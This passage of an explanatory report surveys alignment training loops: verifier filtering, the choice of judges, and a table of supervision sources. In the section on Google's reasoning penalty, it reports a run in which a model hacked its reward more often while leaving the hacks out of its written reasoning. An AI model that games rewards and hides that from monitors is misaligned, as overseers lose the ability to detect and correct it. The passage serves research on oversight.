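These experiments measured how well models predict or reproduce data, not how they behave. An alignment loop is also often meant to change some of the model's original behaviour. Even so, the results suggest the easy precaution of keeping the original examples of refusals and honest answers in every round's training data. DICE did something similar by mixing its first preference pairs into each round.

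### Filtering with an outside verifier

A loop can also discard its own bad data, if something outside it can recognise what is bad. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-term effect for a linear model. A verifier accepts or rejects each generated example according to its own imperfect idea of the truth, $\theta_c$, and each new model $\theta_k$ trains only on accepted examples. They proved that

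$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2+\text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is below 1 and the noise disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's idea of the truth and not at the truth itself. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose the right value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the model's distance from that estimate, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to 1 to zero, then rises towards 1. A developer who saw only the first two rounds would conclude that the verifier was excellent. Similarly, if a judge slightly overrates caution, an overconfident model could improve at first, pass through a good balance, and then become evasive.

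Yi and colleagues tested the theory with a model that generates handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping only the 10 per cent that a separate network rated most realistic. Image quality collapsed without this filtering, but with it the model scored 21.2 on a standard measure where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images.

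This does not mean that 500 images were enough, because the best verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images and its verdicts brought information about them into the loop. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an earlier plateau or a decline. If a verifier accepts a tenth of all images, each verdict supplies at most 0.47 bits, so a thousand verdicts hold about as much information as 60 characters of plain text. Verdicts can still help because a loop can collect a great many of them and the model has already learned roughly what a digit looks like.

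In a second test, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds, and a verifier kept those whose wording best matched human reference summaries. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the unfiltered version made no clear progress. The verifier used the reference summaries in every round, so the experiment had a good deal of human supervision.

### Why a stronger judge can choose worse

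In most of these experiments, a better-informed judge produced a better model. But a judge has to be good at spotting the particular mistakes of the model it supervises, and general ability doesn't guarantee that. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) filtered news summaries written by Llama-2. Training on the summaries Llama-2 selected from its own work gave better results than training on those selected by Llama-3, a newer and stronger model.

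They offer a way to predict which judge will work. Let $\phi$ be the share of correct answers that a judge keeps and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones. In a simple problem with two possible labels and unlimited data, training on the kept answers succeeds as long as the original error rate is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

A judge that keeps 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones can tolerate up to two thirds of the answers it sees being wrong. Above that, most of the answers it keeps are wrong, and the trained model learns to give wrong answers. The formula is optimistic for real loops because, as Yi and colleagues point out, it treats errors as random noise. If a judge always accepts the same kind of mistake, more data won't average it out.

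A developer could use a small number of human labels to choose between candidate judges. People would mark 200 of the model's answers as right or wrong, and the developer would count how many of each every judge accepts. If half the answers were wrong, this would measure each judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to reject a bad judge. The developer would need a new sample as the model changed.

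Feng and colleagues also found that a model they tested often failed to pick out its own good answers. They trained it to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a linear algebra problem whose answers a computer can check. For 60.4 per cent of matrices, at least one of the 50 candidate answers the model rated most likely was accurate to within 1 per cent. When they used the model's own probabilities to choose among those candidates, the chosen answer was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent of matrices, slightly fewer than when the model took the most likely next token at each step.

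A separate judge may also miss a model's mistakes if it has learned the same ones. This is a risk when both models come from one family, as in Song and colleagues' runs with a stronger judge and in the grading of Anthropic's automated researchers. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the mistakes.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Even an accurate outside signal can do damage if training applies it to the wrong part of a model's output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning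 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent figure reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Hacking would have appeared to fall modestly to someone who monitored only the reasoning, and dramatically to someone who counted suspicious words.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them, although it comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,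 reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows. A model with that ability might more easily learn to leave hacks out of its reasoning.

The incident matters for any loop whose judge reads the model's reasoning. A developer can look for problems in the reasoning, but if the judge's verdicts also become training targets, the model can improve its score by leaving out evidence of those problems. ANCHOR's supervisor also comments on reasoning, but the pressure is weaker because its comments affect the prompt and not the reward. Still, the system prompt tells the model to treat them as a "mandatory safety audit". To test whether supervised models hide more of their mistakes, researchers would have to check the models' actions separately from what they write.

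### Sources of supervision compared

Fixed tests avoid some of these problems because their answers don't change when the model does, but they cover only what somebody thought to include. Yang and colleagues also warn that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date. In the table, "independence" means the degree to which a source's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model being trained.

| Source of the signal | Cost | Independence | Coverage | Typical failure |
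|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities or majority vote | Very low | None | Any task where answers can be ranked or compared | Makes confident mistakes permanent |
| The model as judge, with written principles | Low | Low | Faults visible in the text | Overrates length and style, and misses what the model doesn't know |
| A separate AI judge or supervisor | Low per label, plus the hardware to run it | Moderate, and lower within one model family | Whatever its instructions and knowledge allow | Pulls the model towards the judge's own bias |
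| A weaker supervisor, human or AI | Low for a small model, high for people | Often high | Good on easy cases, poor on hard ones | The stronger model copies its mistakes |
| Human labels | Over ten times the cost of AI labels in Lee and colleagues' estimate | High | Work that people can judge in the time available | Disagreement, and approval of errors that people can't see |
| A program or proof checker | Low per check | Very high | Tasks with a formal right answer | Gives no information about harm or intent |
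| A fixed test with known answers | High to write, low to reuse | High until the loop starts to optimise for it | Only the behaviour in the test | Scores rise while other behaviour stays the same or gets worse |
| Original data kept in every round | Low once collected | High | Behaviour recorded at the start | Limits decline but adds nothing new, and preserves old faults |
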